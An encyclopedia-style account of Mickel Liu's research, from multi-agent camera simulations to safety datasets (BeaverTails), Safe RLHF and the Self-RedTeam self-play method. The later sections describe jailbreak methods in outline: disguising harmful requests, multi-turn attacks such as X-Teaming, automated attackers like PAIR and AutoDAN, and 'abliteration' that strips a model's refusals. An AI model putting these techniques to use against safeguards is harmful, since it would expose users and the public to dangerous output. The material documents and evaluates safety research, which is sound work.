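# Mickel Liu: education, research and career from Peking University to the University of Washington

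## Education and first research on cooperating agents, to early 2023

Mickel Liu is a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Washington who works on reinforcement learning and the safety of language models. On a personal homepage, Liu lists research interests in aligning AI agents with human interests and getting self-interested agents to collaborate and reach agreement. Liu's earliest papers, from 2022 and early 2023, are about groups of simulated cameras, not language.

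Liu entered Peking University in 2020 for a master's degree and published a first paper there in 2022. In 2023 Liu turned to language models, as joint first author of the safety dataset BeaverTails and a contributor to Safe RLHF, a training method that builds on it. Liu's doctorate, under Tim Althoff and Natasha Jaques, began in January 2024 and a visiting post at Meta began in September 2025, according to *Mickel Liu*, a copy of Liu's professional profile on the recruitment site Stackforce. The CSAuthors bibliography *Mickel Liu* lists eleven separate works up to 2025, in twelve entries because BeaverTails appears twice.

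### Education

Liu did a master's at Peking University's School of Computer Science and held a China Scholarship Council fellowship from 2020 to 2023. Yizhou Wang and Yaodong Yang mentored Liu. Wang had co-written papers since 2018 on cameras that learn to follow a moving object. Yang led the university's research theme on multi-agent systems, which Peking University's *Multi-Agent* (2022) describes as combining deep reinforcement learning and game theory. Liu's first two papers fall roughly where the two mentors' interests overlap.

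The evidence for the years before 2020 is thinner. According to Stackforce, Liu studied chemical engineering at the University of Toronto from 2015 to 2020 and earned a Bachelor of Applied Science, which Liu's homepage does not mention. Stackforce also lists a research internship at the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) from February 2022 to June 2023. Both early papers list BIGAI among Liu's affiliations, which supports the connection but not the exact dates.

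### Reinforcement learning with one agent and with many

In reinforcement learning (RL), a system learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, usually a neural network. Training repeats a loop in which the policy acts, the environment returns a new situation and a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that turned out better than expected more likely. Because an action's reward may come only later, the algorithm tries to maximize the sum of future rewards, with distant ones counting slightly less.

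Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several agents whose rewards depend on one another's actions. If a team receives a single score, the score doesn't show which agents contributed to it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and they call an agent that does little and benefits from its teammates' work a "lazy agent".

Some agents are opponents, as in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain equals the other side's loss. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. A common way to look for good strategies is self-play, in which one model plays every side of a game.

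Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the same loop to language models. The model is the policy and each next word is an action. No simulator can score an essay or a piece of advice, so developers ask people to choose between pairs of answers and fit a second model, called the reward model, to those choices. They then train the language model using the reward model's scores in place of a human judge's.

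### MATE: cameras against moving targets

Liu's first paper, *MATE* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2022), released the Multi-Agent Tracking Environment, a two-dimensional simulation for testing agents in which a team of cameras tries to keep a team of vehicles in view. The paper appeared in the datasets and benchmarks track of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Liu contributed as second of six authors, after Xuehai Pan, but did not lead the work.

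Xu, Zhong and Wang, from the same circle, had already trained sensors to cover as many targets as possible in *Learning Multi-Agent Coordination for Enhancing Target Coverage in Directional Sensor Networks* (2020), but their targets moved at random and nothing blocked the sensors' view. MATE added obstacles and, more importantly, targets that can learn.

A camera in MATE stays in one place and sees a sector shaped like a slice of pie. It observes its own settings and the public details of anything inside the sector, such as a vehicle's position and whether it carries a load. Obstacles block the camera's view, but it still has a set chance of detecting a vehicle behind one. The designers added this chance so that the vehicles would not rely entirely on hiding. The camera can rotate and zoom. Zooming keeps the sector's area constant, so the sector narrows as the camera sees farther.

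The vehicles, which the paper calls targets, carry cargo between four warehouses in the corners of the map. Each vehicle senses everything within a circle around it, even behind obstacles, and chooses how far and in which direction to move. Some vehicles are twice as fast as the others but carry half as much.

By default, the camera team's reward is the coverage rate, the fraction of targets in view. The target team's reward has two parts. "Freight" is a fixed amount for each completed delivery. "Bounty" is a premium on the cargo that shrinks with every time step, and shrinks further if a camera spots the target carrying it. A target that hides behind an obstacle avoids the further reduction, but its bounty keeps shrinking while it waits.

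MATE can also run as a zero-sum game, where the cameras receive the target team's reward with the sign reversed. Coverage then earns the cameras reward only to the extent that it reduces deliveries, and they get nothing for watching an empty vehicle.

Pan and colleagues first trained one team at a time against opponents that followed fixed, hand-written rules. The cameras did best when the network made only a high-level choice, once every five steps, and a hand-written rule carried it out. With that design, letting the cameras exchange messages helped little. Messages helped the targets more, and some target teams split into roles that Pan and colleagues called "distractors" and "running backs".

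A fixed opponent is a weak teacher, however. The learner treats it as part of the scenery, fits its habits closely, and may fail against anyone who behaves differently. So the team also trained both sides together in the zero-sum game, and compared three ways of choosing whom each side practises against:

- In self-play, each side meets the other's latest policy. Cameras and targets are too unlike for one model to play both, so this was an asymmetric version with a separate policy for each team.
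- In fictitious self-play, each side meets a policy drawn at random, with equal chances, from all the other side's past versions.
- In PSRO-Nash (policy space response oracles with a Nash solver), each side also meets past versions, but in proportions that approximate a Nash equilibrium.

Old versions are kept because a policy that beats the latest opponent may lose to an earlier one. A learner that faces only the latest opponent can cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors.

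Success was measured by exploitability, which is how much a team gains by switching to its best possible reply while the other team's policies stay fixed, averaged over the two teams. At a Nash equilibrium, it is zero. PSRO-Nash and self-play both produced policies that were less exploitable than those trained against fixed opponents. Fictitious self-play improved more slowly, which Pan and colleagues attributed to the random starting policy, because it stays in the pool permanently and is as likely to be selected as any other. The best reply is usually itself a trained policy, so the measured exploitability is too low when training falls short of the true best reply.

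So training both sides made the cameras harder to exploit, though not necessarily higher-scoring against a given opponent. Pan and colleagues wanted this trade-off because they considered a stable policy more useful in deployment than a better but brittle one. In 2025, Liu returned to the idea of a co-evolving adversary, using language models instead of cameras.

### Dividing credit among cameras

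MATE rewards each team as a unit and does not address the credit assignment problem. Ci, Liu and colleagues (2023) addressed it in the next paper, *Proactive Multi-Camera Collaboration For 3D Human Pose Estimation*, where they trained flying cameras to reconstruct the posture of one person walking in a crowd. The paper appeared at ICLR 2023, another leading machine learning conference. Hai Ci, Liu and Pan share first authorship, so this is the earliest paper with Liu in a lead role.

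Pose estimation means locating a person's joints. A single image gives only their two-dimensional positions, but a computer can triangulate them in three dimensions from two or more views taken from known positions. In a crowd, passers-by keep blocking the view of fixed cameras, but cameras on drones can move to avoid this. In the simulation, each camera detects the people in its own image, broadcasts its detections and position, and decides where to fly next without a central controller. The policy controls the camera's movement along three axes, and a hand-written rule controls where it points.

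Ci and colleagues start with a team reward for accuracy. They calculate it by passing the average distance between the estimated and true joint positions through a smoothing function. An error of zero gives a reward of 1, an error of 50 millimetres gives 0.6, and an error of 100 millimetres gives 0. A single camera scores 0 because it cannot triangulate. If every camera receives this shared reward, one camera with a blocked view lowers the reward for all the others, and nothing in the reward identifies which camera is responsible.

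Their remedy borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it answers the question of how to split a joint payoff fairly. Suppose the members of a team join one at a time, and note how much the payoff changes as each one arrives. The change depends on who is already there, so repeat the exercise for every possible order of arrival. A member's Shapley value is the average change it brings. In symbols, for member *i* of a team of *n*:

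φ(i) = Σ over S of ( |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( r(S with i) − r(S) )

Here S runs over every group that leaves out *i*, |S| is the size of the group, and r is the payoff a group would get on its own. The factorials count the orders of arrival in which exactly the members of S come before *i*.

In an example with invented scores, cameras A and B have a clear view, while a pedestrian partly blocks camera C's view. A and B together would score 0.9, and either of them paired with C would score 0.3. All three together would score 0.6, because C's bad view worsens the reconstruction that A and B would produce.

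| Order of arrival | Change from A | Change from B | Change from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | +0.9 | −0.3 |
| A, C, B | 0 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| B, A, C | +0.9 | 0 | −0.3 |
| B, C, A | +0.3 | 0 | +0.3 |
| C, A, B | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0 |
| C, B, A | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

Shapley values always add up to the team's actual score, which here is 0.6. Ci and colleagues multiply each camera's value by the number of cameras to bring it back to the scale of the team reward, and call the result the Collaborative Triangulation Contribution Reward. A and B receive 0.9 each and C receives nothing. Under the shared reward, all three would have received 0.6, and C would have had much less reason to move.

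With only two cameras, the method changes nothing, because each camera receives exactly the team reward. With more cameras, the computation grows quickly. A team of five has 26 groups of two or more to score at every step. The calculation also needs the person's true posture, which is available in a simulator but not on a real street. These limits apply only during training, because the trained policy acts without any reward.

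Xu, Zhong and Wang had already used a Shapley-based credit method as a baseline in MARL in 2020, and Ci and colleagues added a version for triangulation. *Submodular Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Effective Online Distributed Task Allocation* (2026) uses a related idea, rewarding each agent with the amount the team would lose if that agent alone dropped out. This takes less computation and would give A and B 0.3 and C −0.3 in the example. Agents trained this way coordinated better than agents that shared a reward for the team's progress since the previous step. The two rewards differ in timing as well as in who gets the credit, so the comparison only suggests that individual credit helps.

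Alongside the new reward, Ci and colleagues had the network predict where the person, the pedestrians and the cameras would be next, and what the team would score. They trained in an otherwise empty scene with one to six people. There, three fixed cameras had an average error of 122.4 millimetres, and three cameras using the full method had 56.7. Most of that gain came from moving the cameras. Three cameras that followed the person in a rigid triangle, without any learning, reduced the error to 70.0, about four fifths of the full improvement. The new reward and the prediction tasks together account for the last 13 millimetres. The prediction tasks helped less as the team grew, so in larger teams the reward probably accounted for most of the gain from the two.

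The paper also reports that three moving cameras beat five fixed ones. This is true with plain triangulation, but mostly not when the fixed cameras use better processing, such as RANSAC, a standard technique for discarding outlying measurements. The errors below are in millimetres and come from scenes with six people. Each fixed-camera figure is from the best of four processing methods.

| Scene | 3 fixed | 3 moving | 5 fixed | 5 moving |
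|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty scene | 123.3 | 73.3 | 72.3 | 51.6 |
| School gym | 132.6 | 99.4 | 76.8 | 64.6 |
| City street | 160.3 | 103.6 | 94.1 | 61.9 |
| Wilderness | 139.2 | 72.6 | 74.9 | 54.3 |

Five well-processed fixed cameras are more accurate than three moving ones in every scene except the wilderness. This comparison slightly disadvantages the moving cameras, which did not use RANSAC here; adding it in a separate test cut their five-camera error from 46.7 to 35.0. With equal numbers of cameras, the moving ones are more accurate in all four scenes, three of which were not used in training. Adding more fixed cameras does not close the gap. Ci and colleagues tried layouts of 6 to 24 fixed cameras in the empty scene, and the best, with eight, still had an error of 78.5. They attribute this to errors in the software that finds joints in each 2D image, which extra views do not remove.

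All of this research was done in simulation. The cameras had exact data on their own positions, their messages always arrived, and the system had a catalogue of everyone who would appear. The virtual people moved according to hand-made animations, and Ci and colleagues expect the policies to perform poorly on movements that were not in the training data. Both this paper and MATE warn that the same techniques could be used for repressive surveillance.

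## Language model safety research in Yaodong Yang's group, 2023

Liu began working on language models in 2023 with PKU-Alignment, a Peking University research team that develops ways to make language models safer and publishes its code. Yaodong Yang, one of Liu's two mentors, leads the team, according to Peking University's *LLM Safety Alignment Center*.

Four people were Liu's co-authors on every project described here: Jiaming Ji, Juntao Dai (who also publishes as Josef Dai), Xuehai Pan and Ruiyang Sun.

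Liu contributed to OmniSafe, a software library that collects many algorithms for safe reinforcement learning in one framework. In safe reinforcement learning, an agent has to earn reward while keeping a second number, the cost, below a set limit. For example, a robot might earn reward for reaching a goal and incur cost for each collision. The author list on Liu's homepage places Liu ninth of ten and marks Ji, Jiayi Zhou and Borong Zhang, but not Liu, as core developers.

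The team then applied the same idea to language models, with helpfulness as the reward and harm as the cost. This required data in which people had judged helpfulness and harm separately.

### BeaverTails: separate judgements of help and harm

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) released such data in *BeaverTails*, which appeared in the datasets and benchmarks track of NeurIPS 2023. Ji, Liu and Dai are equal first authors, listed in random order.

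The team started from more than 28,000 prompts that earlier researchers had collected for red-teaming, which means searching for prompts that make a model behave badly so that developers can fix it. Where a prompt came from a longer conversation, the team kept only the opening question, and it added context to questions that were too short to make sense. For the first release, the team used Alpaca-7B, a small model from Stanford, to generate several different answers to each of about 7,700 questions.

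More than 70 paid annotators judged the results. At first they did everything in one pass, and after two weeks much of the ranking data was unusable, because annotators and researchers disagreed about what counts as a harmless answer to a harmful question. The team split the work into two stages, which raised agreement in its quality checks by about 15%:

1. Annotators check a question and its answer, taken together, against 14 categories of harm. They label the pair safe only if it poses no risk in any of them.
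2. Annotators see one question with several labelled answers and rank the answers twice, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. In the harmlessness ranking, every safe answer must come above every unsafe one.

The 14 categories are hate speech, discrimination, violence, financial and property crime, privacy violation, drugs and weapons, non-violent unethical behaviour, sexual content, controversial topics, terrorism and organized crime, self-harm, animal abuse, child abuse, and misinformation about ethics, law or safety. A pair can fall into several categories.

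Annotators judge the question and answer together, so a dangerous question followed by a refusal counts as safe. *CourtGuard* (2026) points out that these labels are inconsistent with those in many other moderation datasets, which treat the question's harmful intent as a reason to label the pair unsafe.

For the helpfulness ranking, annotators were instructed to set law and morality aside and judge only whether the answer does what the user wanted. The resulting order can be the reverse of the harmlessness ranking. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), which used the same scheme, gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. Answer A refuses and mentions the legal risks, while answer B is complete and well organized. B ranks higher for helpfulness, A ranks higher for harmlessness, and only A is labeled "safe". An annotator who could give only one ranking would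 have to decide how much help outweighs how much harm, and two careful annotators could easily disagree.

The safety label matters because a ranking only compares answers, so a dangerous answer can rank first if the other is also dangerous. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited a similar dataset from the AI company Anthropic that has rankings but no safety label. Of the answers they checked that annotators had preferred as less harmful, 43.7% were still harmful.

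The larger of the two BeaverTails releases has 333,963 safety labels and 361,903 pairs of answers ranked on each of the two scales. The safety labels cover 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs, built on 16,851 questions, and about three people labelled each pair. About 55% of the labels are "unsafe".

Annotators agreed on 81.68% of the safety labels, but on only 62.39% of the helpfulness and 60.91% of the harmlessness comparisons. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time, so the rankings are noisy. *CourtGuard* notes that even the figure for safety labels implies a fair number of borderline cases.

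To test whether separate judgements improve a model, Ji and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B in several ways on the smaller release and had GPT-4 compare each trained model with the original. The table gives the share of comparisons that each trained model won.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rankings, with Safe RLHF | 85.57% | 82.57% |
| One combined ranking, with ordinary RLHF | 65.07% | 68.64% |
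| Harm score from 14 yes-or-no classifiers instead of rankings | 74.00% | 64.50% |
| Anthropic's earlier dataset | 64.93% | 66.21% |

The gap between the top two rows is large, but the Safe RLHF model had both separate rankings and a different training algorithm. The table alone therefore cannot show how much the separate rankings contributed.

Dai and colleagues compared separate and combined labels on the same answers, taken from the first round of their own project. Annotators agreed on 69.00% of helpfulness judgements and 66.53% of safety judgements, compared with 61.65% when they had to give one combined preference. This modestly supports separating the two. In BeaverTails, which used different answers, agreement on the separate rankings was only about as high as agreement on the combined preference in this comparison.

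### Safe RLHF: a limit on harm

*Safe RLHF* describes the algorithm in the top row and was accepted as a spotlight paper at ICLR 2024. Dai, Pan, Sun and Ji share first authorship, and Liu is sixth of eight authors.

Where ordinary RLHF has one reward model, Safe RLHF has two scoring models. The reward model *R* learns from the helpfulness rankings, on the assumption that the chance of a person preferring answer B to answer A depends on the difference between their scores:

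P(B preferred to A) = σ( R(B) − R(A) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A 2-point lead corresponds to being preferred about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to fit the annotators' choices.

The cost model *C* rates only how harmful an answer is. It learns from the harmlessness rankings in the same way, with the more harmful answer getting the higher score. An additional training term uses the safety labels to push the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below zero. In the serial killer example, the reward model should learn that R(B) > R(A), and the cost model that C(B) > 0 > C(A). Without the fixed zero point, the scores would show which answer is worse but not whether either is acceptable, so a limit on harm would have no reference point.

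Dai and colleagues would ideally have required a cost of zero or less for every answer. Reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce that, so they limited the average instead:

maximize the average of R, subject to: average of C ≤ −d

The number *d* sets how strict the limit is. It was 0 in the first round of training and 3 in the next two, when the average cost had to be −3 or lower. Because the limit applies to the average, individual answers can still be harmful. For example, four answers with costs of −6, −6, −6 and +4 meet the limit with an average of −3.5, although the last one is harmful.

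A technique called the Lagrangian method turns this into a problem that ordinary training can handle. It subtracts the cost from the reward after multiplying it by a number λ, the Lagrange multiplier, which acts as the price of harm. The model trains on

( R − λC ) / ( 1 + λ )

together with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. At λ = 1, reward and cost carry equal weight. At λ = 3, cost carries three quarters of it.

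The price changes as training goes on. Let *J* be the amount by which the recent average cost exceeds the limit, so that *J* is positive when the model breaks the limit and negative when it stays within it. After each step,

ln λ(new) = ln λ(old) + α × λ(old) × J

where α is a small step size. Take λ = 1 and α = 0.04, the starting values in the third round. If the average cost is 2 points over the limit, λ rises to about 1.08, and the next update gives harm a little more weight. If the cost is 2 points under the limit, λ falls to about 0.92 and helpfulness counts for more. As long as the model breaks the limit, the price keeps rising. Working with the logarithm keeps λ above zero.

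Dai and colleagues also tested a simpler alternative, fixing the weight in advance. They tried seven weights from 0.01 to 100, using the same two kinds of score. Very low and very high weights improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better overall but still fell short of Safe RLHF, with GPT-4 as the judge. Since all of these runs used separate scores, adjusting the weight during training seems to add a benefit beyond that of separating the scores.

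The team ran the process three times, starting from Alpaca-7B and producing Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. In each round, annotators labelled new answers from the current model, and the team trained new reward and cost models before training the language model. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the latest model by hand and added the prompts that succeeded. Liu's later Self-RedTeam method uses a language model to do this work.

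On the team's evaluation prompts, annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Human judges also found Beaver-v3 more helpful, so the drop did not come simply from refusing everything. Its Elo rating, a score computed from head-to-head comparisons, was 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, this means judges would prefer Beaver-v3's answer about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

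These 2023 results come from a small model that began with little protection. The team wrote part of the evaluation set and drew another part from its own red-teaming, so the 2.45% figure applies to familiar kinds of attack, each a single question with no follow-up. The cost model also made mistakes. It correctly classified 95.62% of test answers as safe or unsafe in the first round but only about 85% in the next two, and training can limit only the harm that the cost model detects.

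Later researchers have worked on enforcing the limit more reliably. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the finished model will meet the limit, and proposes a version that meets it with high probability. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also requires every version of the model that runs during training to stay within the limit. Dai and colleagues did not aim for this, and the multiplier in their method reacts after the model has already broken the limit.

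### PKU-SafeRLHF and later criticism

Ji and others in the group followed BeaverTails with a new dataset, presented in *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. Liu is not an author of the paper. The dataset has about 265,000 question-answer pairs from 44,600 prompts, most of them written by language models. People and AI labelled the data together.

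It replaces the 14 categories of harm with 19, adding some such as copyright, cybercrime, human trafficking and environmental damage. It also grades each unsafe pair by severity:

- Minor harm is short-term, affects individuals, and needs no outside help to put right.
- Moderate harm usually breaks the law and seriously hurts individuals, or has a limited effect on groups. It calls for government or professional intervention.
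- Severe harm is widespread and lasting, often targets groups, and takes national or international resources to deal with.

BeaverTails recorded the type of harm but not its severity, so advice on picking a pocket and advice on a large fraud would both be labeled financial and property crime.

In the paper's first version, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) trained three generations of Alpaca on each dataset and compared every trained model with its starting point. Models trained on the new data with separate rankings won more of the harmlessness comparisons in all three cases:

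| Starting model | Trained on BeaverTails | Trained on PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 83.7% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca2-7B | 63.8% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca3-8B | 77.1% | 92.5% |

The gap is small for Alpaca-7B, which generated answers for BeaverTails, and much larger for the two newer models, which generated answers only for the new dataset. Part of the improvement may therefore come from training each model on answers like its own.

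The sharpest outside criticism of PKU-SafeRLHF's rankings comes from Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026). In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, they wanted to use the dataset for direct preference optimization, which trains a language model to favour the "chosen" answer in each pair without using a reward model. They objected that the chosen answer is merely the safer of the two. They had GPT-4o-mini check 43,452 pairs, and it classed 82.2% of the chosen answers as unsafe. They called the safety labels "effectively inverted" and kept only the pairs with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one.

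They are right that "safer" does not mean "safe", and training on the rankings alone risks teaching a model to give harmful answers. But calling the rankings "inverted" goes too far, because they still correctly place the less harmful of two harmful answers first. The dataset also includes the separate safe-or-unsafe labels that Safe RLHF's cost model needs, and users can filter by them.

The 82.2% figure is hard to reconcile with those labels, which mark about half of all pairs as safe, because the safer of two answers should be safe at least as often as an average answer. Either GPT-4o-mini's standard was stricter than the annotators', or the pairs that Kumar and colleagues checked differed from the rest. Ji and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

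Other researchers still use the group's models as well as its data. For example, *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures harm using a cost model that PKU-Alignment released with Safe RLHF.

### Baichuan

Liu also spent time at Baichuan, a Chinese company that develops language models, and is an author of its 2023 technical report *Baichuan 2*. The report describes a family of models that the company trained from scratch on 2.6 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, and released for download. According to Liu's homepage, the models matched or beat other open models of similar size on several standard tests of the time.

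According to the homepage, Liu "participated in the open-sourcing" of the models, but it gives no job title or dates. The author list has more than 50 names in alphabetical order, including Ji, Dai, Pan and Sun, so it does not show what else Liu did there.

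## The move to the University of Washington and the Self-RedTeam method

Liu's doctorate is at the University of Washington's Paul G. Allen School of Computer Science & Engineering, which also awarded Liu a fellowship. Liu's advisers are Tim Althoff and Natasha Jaques. Althoff's Behavioral Data Science Lab analyses large datasets on how people behave, in areas such as mental health and online misinformation. Jaques's SocialRL lab studies whether AI systems can learn from people and from each other, as social animals do. Its topics include MARL and RLHF, the two subjects Liu worked on in Beijing.

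The January 2024 start date comes only from Liu's Stackforce profile. Jaques's lab opened in the same month, which fits the date but does not confirm it. The profile also lists Liu as a student collaborator at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) from May to July 2024. Liu's main Washington paper uses Ai2's tools for its safety tests.

Liu and Liwei Jiang are equal first authors of *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. The paper presents Self-RedTeam, a method in which a language model writes attacks against itself and learns to resist them. It came out in June 2025 and won the Outstanding Paper Award at the AIA workshop of COLM 2025, a conference on language models. It then appeared at ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference.

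### The case against patching

Developers usually make a model safer in repeated rounds, as in Safe RLHF. In each round, red-teamers attack the current version, and developers then train the model on what the red-teamers found.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues argue against this reactive patching because attackers overfit to a model that has stopped changing, while defenders always lag behind new threats. In the recorded talk *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, Jaques (2025) says that an attacker facing a fixed model has no reason to look for another exploit once it finds the one that works best, so the developers receive many examples of the same few weaknesses. If the defender learns during the search, each exploit soon stops working and the attacker has to find a different one.

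The opposing teams in MATE needed separate policies, but one model can both attack and defend a language model because both roles involve reading and writing text.

### One round of the game

1. The training program draws a seed prompt from WildJailbreak, a public collection of prompts for safety training. Half of the 26,000 seeds are harmful requests and half are harmless.
2. The model, under instructions to act as the attacker, rewrites the seed. It tries to disguise a harmful request so that the defender complies, or to make a harmless one look suspicious. The rewrite must stay on topic, and it must stay harmful or harmless like its seed.
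3. The same model, now acting as the defender, answers the rewritten prompt.
4. WildGuard, a moderation model, judges whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal.
5. The training algorithm turns these labels into a reward for each role and updates the shared network, so that moves which worked in either role become more likely.

Half of the seeds skip the rewriting step, so the defender also practices on plain requests. Before writing, each role reasons in text that the other can't see. This lets the attacker plan a disguise without revealing it, and lets the defender consider a request's real purpose.

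The defender's result depends on the prompt as well as the answer. The attacker's result is the opposite.

| Defender's answer | Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Contains harmful content | Loses | Loses |
| Replies without harmful content | Wins | Wins |
| Refuses | Wins | Loses |

The bottom right cell discourages over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests. Without it, a defender could win every round by refusing everything.

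The algorithm compares the attacker's rewards only with other attacker rewards, and the defender's only with other defender rewards. Liu, Jiang and colleagues found this particularly important for good performance. The full method also adds supervised training on 30,000 ordinary examples, with answers from the original model, to preserve the model's general abilities. An experiment takes about two to four hours on four high-end graphics processors.

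### What the safety theorem proves

The paper's Theorem 1 concerns a simplified game in which the defender scores −1 for an unsafe answer and zero or more for a safe one, and the attacker tries to minimize that score. A refusal always counts as safe. According to the theorem, at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing strategy alone, the defender answers every possible prompt safely.

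The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that one prompt draws an unsafe answer at equilibrium. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender to −1, the lowest possible score. At equilibrium the attacker cannot gain by switching strategies, so the defender must already average −1. But the defender could do better by refusing everything, which would score at least zero, so this is not an equilibrium.

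The argument is valid for the simplified game, but it falls far short of making a model "provably robust". It does not guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium, as the paper acknowledges. "Safe" means safe according to the judge, so a harmful answer that WildGuard misses counts as safe. A model that refused every request would also satisfy the theorem but be useless.

The game used in training is also different, because it penalizes refusals of harmless prompts and adds rewards for following the required format and rewriting the seed faithfully. Liu, Jiang and colleagues treat such requirements as limits on which strategies each side may use, and state that the guarantee then applies "verbatim". That conclusion seems premature. Their limits forbid the defender from refusing harmless requests and require the attacker to remain able to write harmless prompts, which rules out both strategies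 in the proof, a defender that always refuses and an attacker that always sends the same harmful prompt. Using a defender that refuses only harmful prompts might repair the argument, but they do not work this out.

### Safety gains on five models

The team trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. One of the Llamas was "abliterated", meaning someone had removed its tendency to refuse. The other four models had already gone through standard safety training.

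The table gives percentages before and after Self-RedTeam. For harmful prompts, it shows the attack success rate, which is the share of prompts that drew a harmful answer, so lower is safer. For harmless prompts, it shows the share that the model answered.

| Model | Plain harmful prompts (WildGuardTest) | Disguised harmful prompts (WildJailbreak) | Harmless prompts that look harmful (WildJailbreak) |
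|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2.2 → 0.5 | 86.6 → 53.9 | 99.2 → 96.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.7 → 0.2 | 86.4 → 48.9 | 99.2 → 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.2 → 0.0 | 74.2 → 37.2 | 99.2 → 96.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.3 → 0.3 | 67.5 → 21.4 | 98.4 → 93.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, abliterated | 55.3 → 1.9 | 99.1 → 24.0 | 99.2 → 80.6 |

The paper's abstract reports safety improvements of "up to 95%", and Jaques called the procedure "95% safer" than RLHF in a talk. For the models with standard safety training, reductions of that size come from plain harmful prompts, which seldom worked even before the procedure was applied. Llama's rate of harmful answers to these prompts fell from 6.3% to 0.3%, a 95% reduction that prevents only six harmful answers per hundred prompts. Its rate on disguised prompts fell by 68%, which is more impressive because it prevents 46 harmful answers per hundred. More than a third of the disguised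 prompts still worked against each Qwen model. Across all nine tests of harmful prompts, the average relative improvement for the four models was between 33% and 45%.

Over-refusal rose modestly in those four models, which answered slightly fewer of the harmless prompts that look harmful but slightly more of the harmless questions in XSTest, another test of over-refusal. It rose more in the abliterated Llama, which now declined about a fifth of the harmless prompts in the last column.

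Jaques also says in the talk that general capabilities did not degrade, which is about right for tests of knowledge such as MMLU. But on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows exact instructions about things like length and format, the four models lost between 6 and 9 percentage points. Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4o's, also fell from 24.7% to 21.4%, while the Qwen models held steady or improved.

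### Attacks that adapt

The benchmarks above use fixed lists of prompts. A determined attacker would instead respond to what the model does, so the team ran three automated attacks on the Qwen models:

- PAIR has a language model rewrite a prompt again and again in light of the target's replies.
- AutoDAN breeds readable prompts with a genetic algorithm, keeping and recombining the ones that work best.
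- X-Teaming spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation, each of which looks innocent. GPT-4o plans the attack and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model carries it out.

| Model | PAIR | AutoDAN | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 29.7 → 14.8 | 51.8 → 45.2 | 88 → 62 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.5 → 18.5 | 55.5 → 33.6 | 88 → 80 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 21.8 → 10.8 | 17.0 → 10.5 | 76 → 66 |

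Every attack success rate fell, and PAIR's dropped by about 40% to 50%. X-Teaming still succeeded 80% of the time against the 7B model, down from 88%. Its test used only 50 harmful behaviours, so if the rate counts behaviours, that drop amounts to four of them. Self-RedTeam's attacker gets a single prompt per round, so the defender never practises against a harmful request that builds up over a conversation, which probably explains some of the weakness.

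### How much self-play contributes

To separate the effects of self-play from those of extra safety training, the team also trained models only as defenders, on a fixed set of prompts. The results for the 14B Qwen model are in percentages, and "ordinary examples" refers to the 30,000 supervised examples.

| Training | Disguised harmful prompts that worked | Harmless prompts that look harmful, answered | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
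|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2 | 99.2 | 36.9 |
| Defender only | 51.4 | 98.3 | 22.5 |
| Defender only, with ordinary examples | 50.5 | 98.8 | 35.5 |
| Self-play | 27.2 | 95.5 | 21.0 |
| Self-play without hidden reasoning | 30.8 | 94.8 | 37.7 |
| Self-play with ordinary examples (Self-RedTeam) | 37.2 | 96.9 | 38.1 |

Self-play produced the safest model, but with hidden reasoning it made general answers much worse. Adding the ordinary examples restored their quality but made the model somewhat less safe. Hidden reasoning seems to have added little on this model, since self-play without it was safer than the full method and nearly as good at general answers. It mattered much more for Llama. After self-play without hidden reasoning, Llama answered only 52.8% of the harmless prompts that look harmful. With hidden reasoning it answered 85.2%, and adding the ordinary examples raised this to 93.6%.

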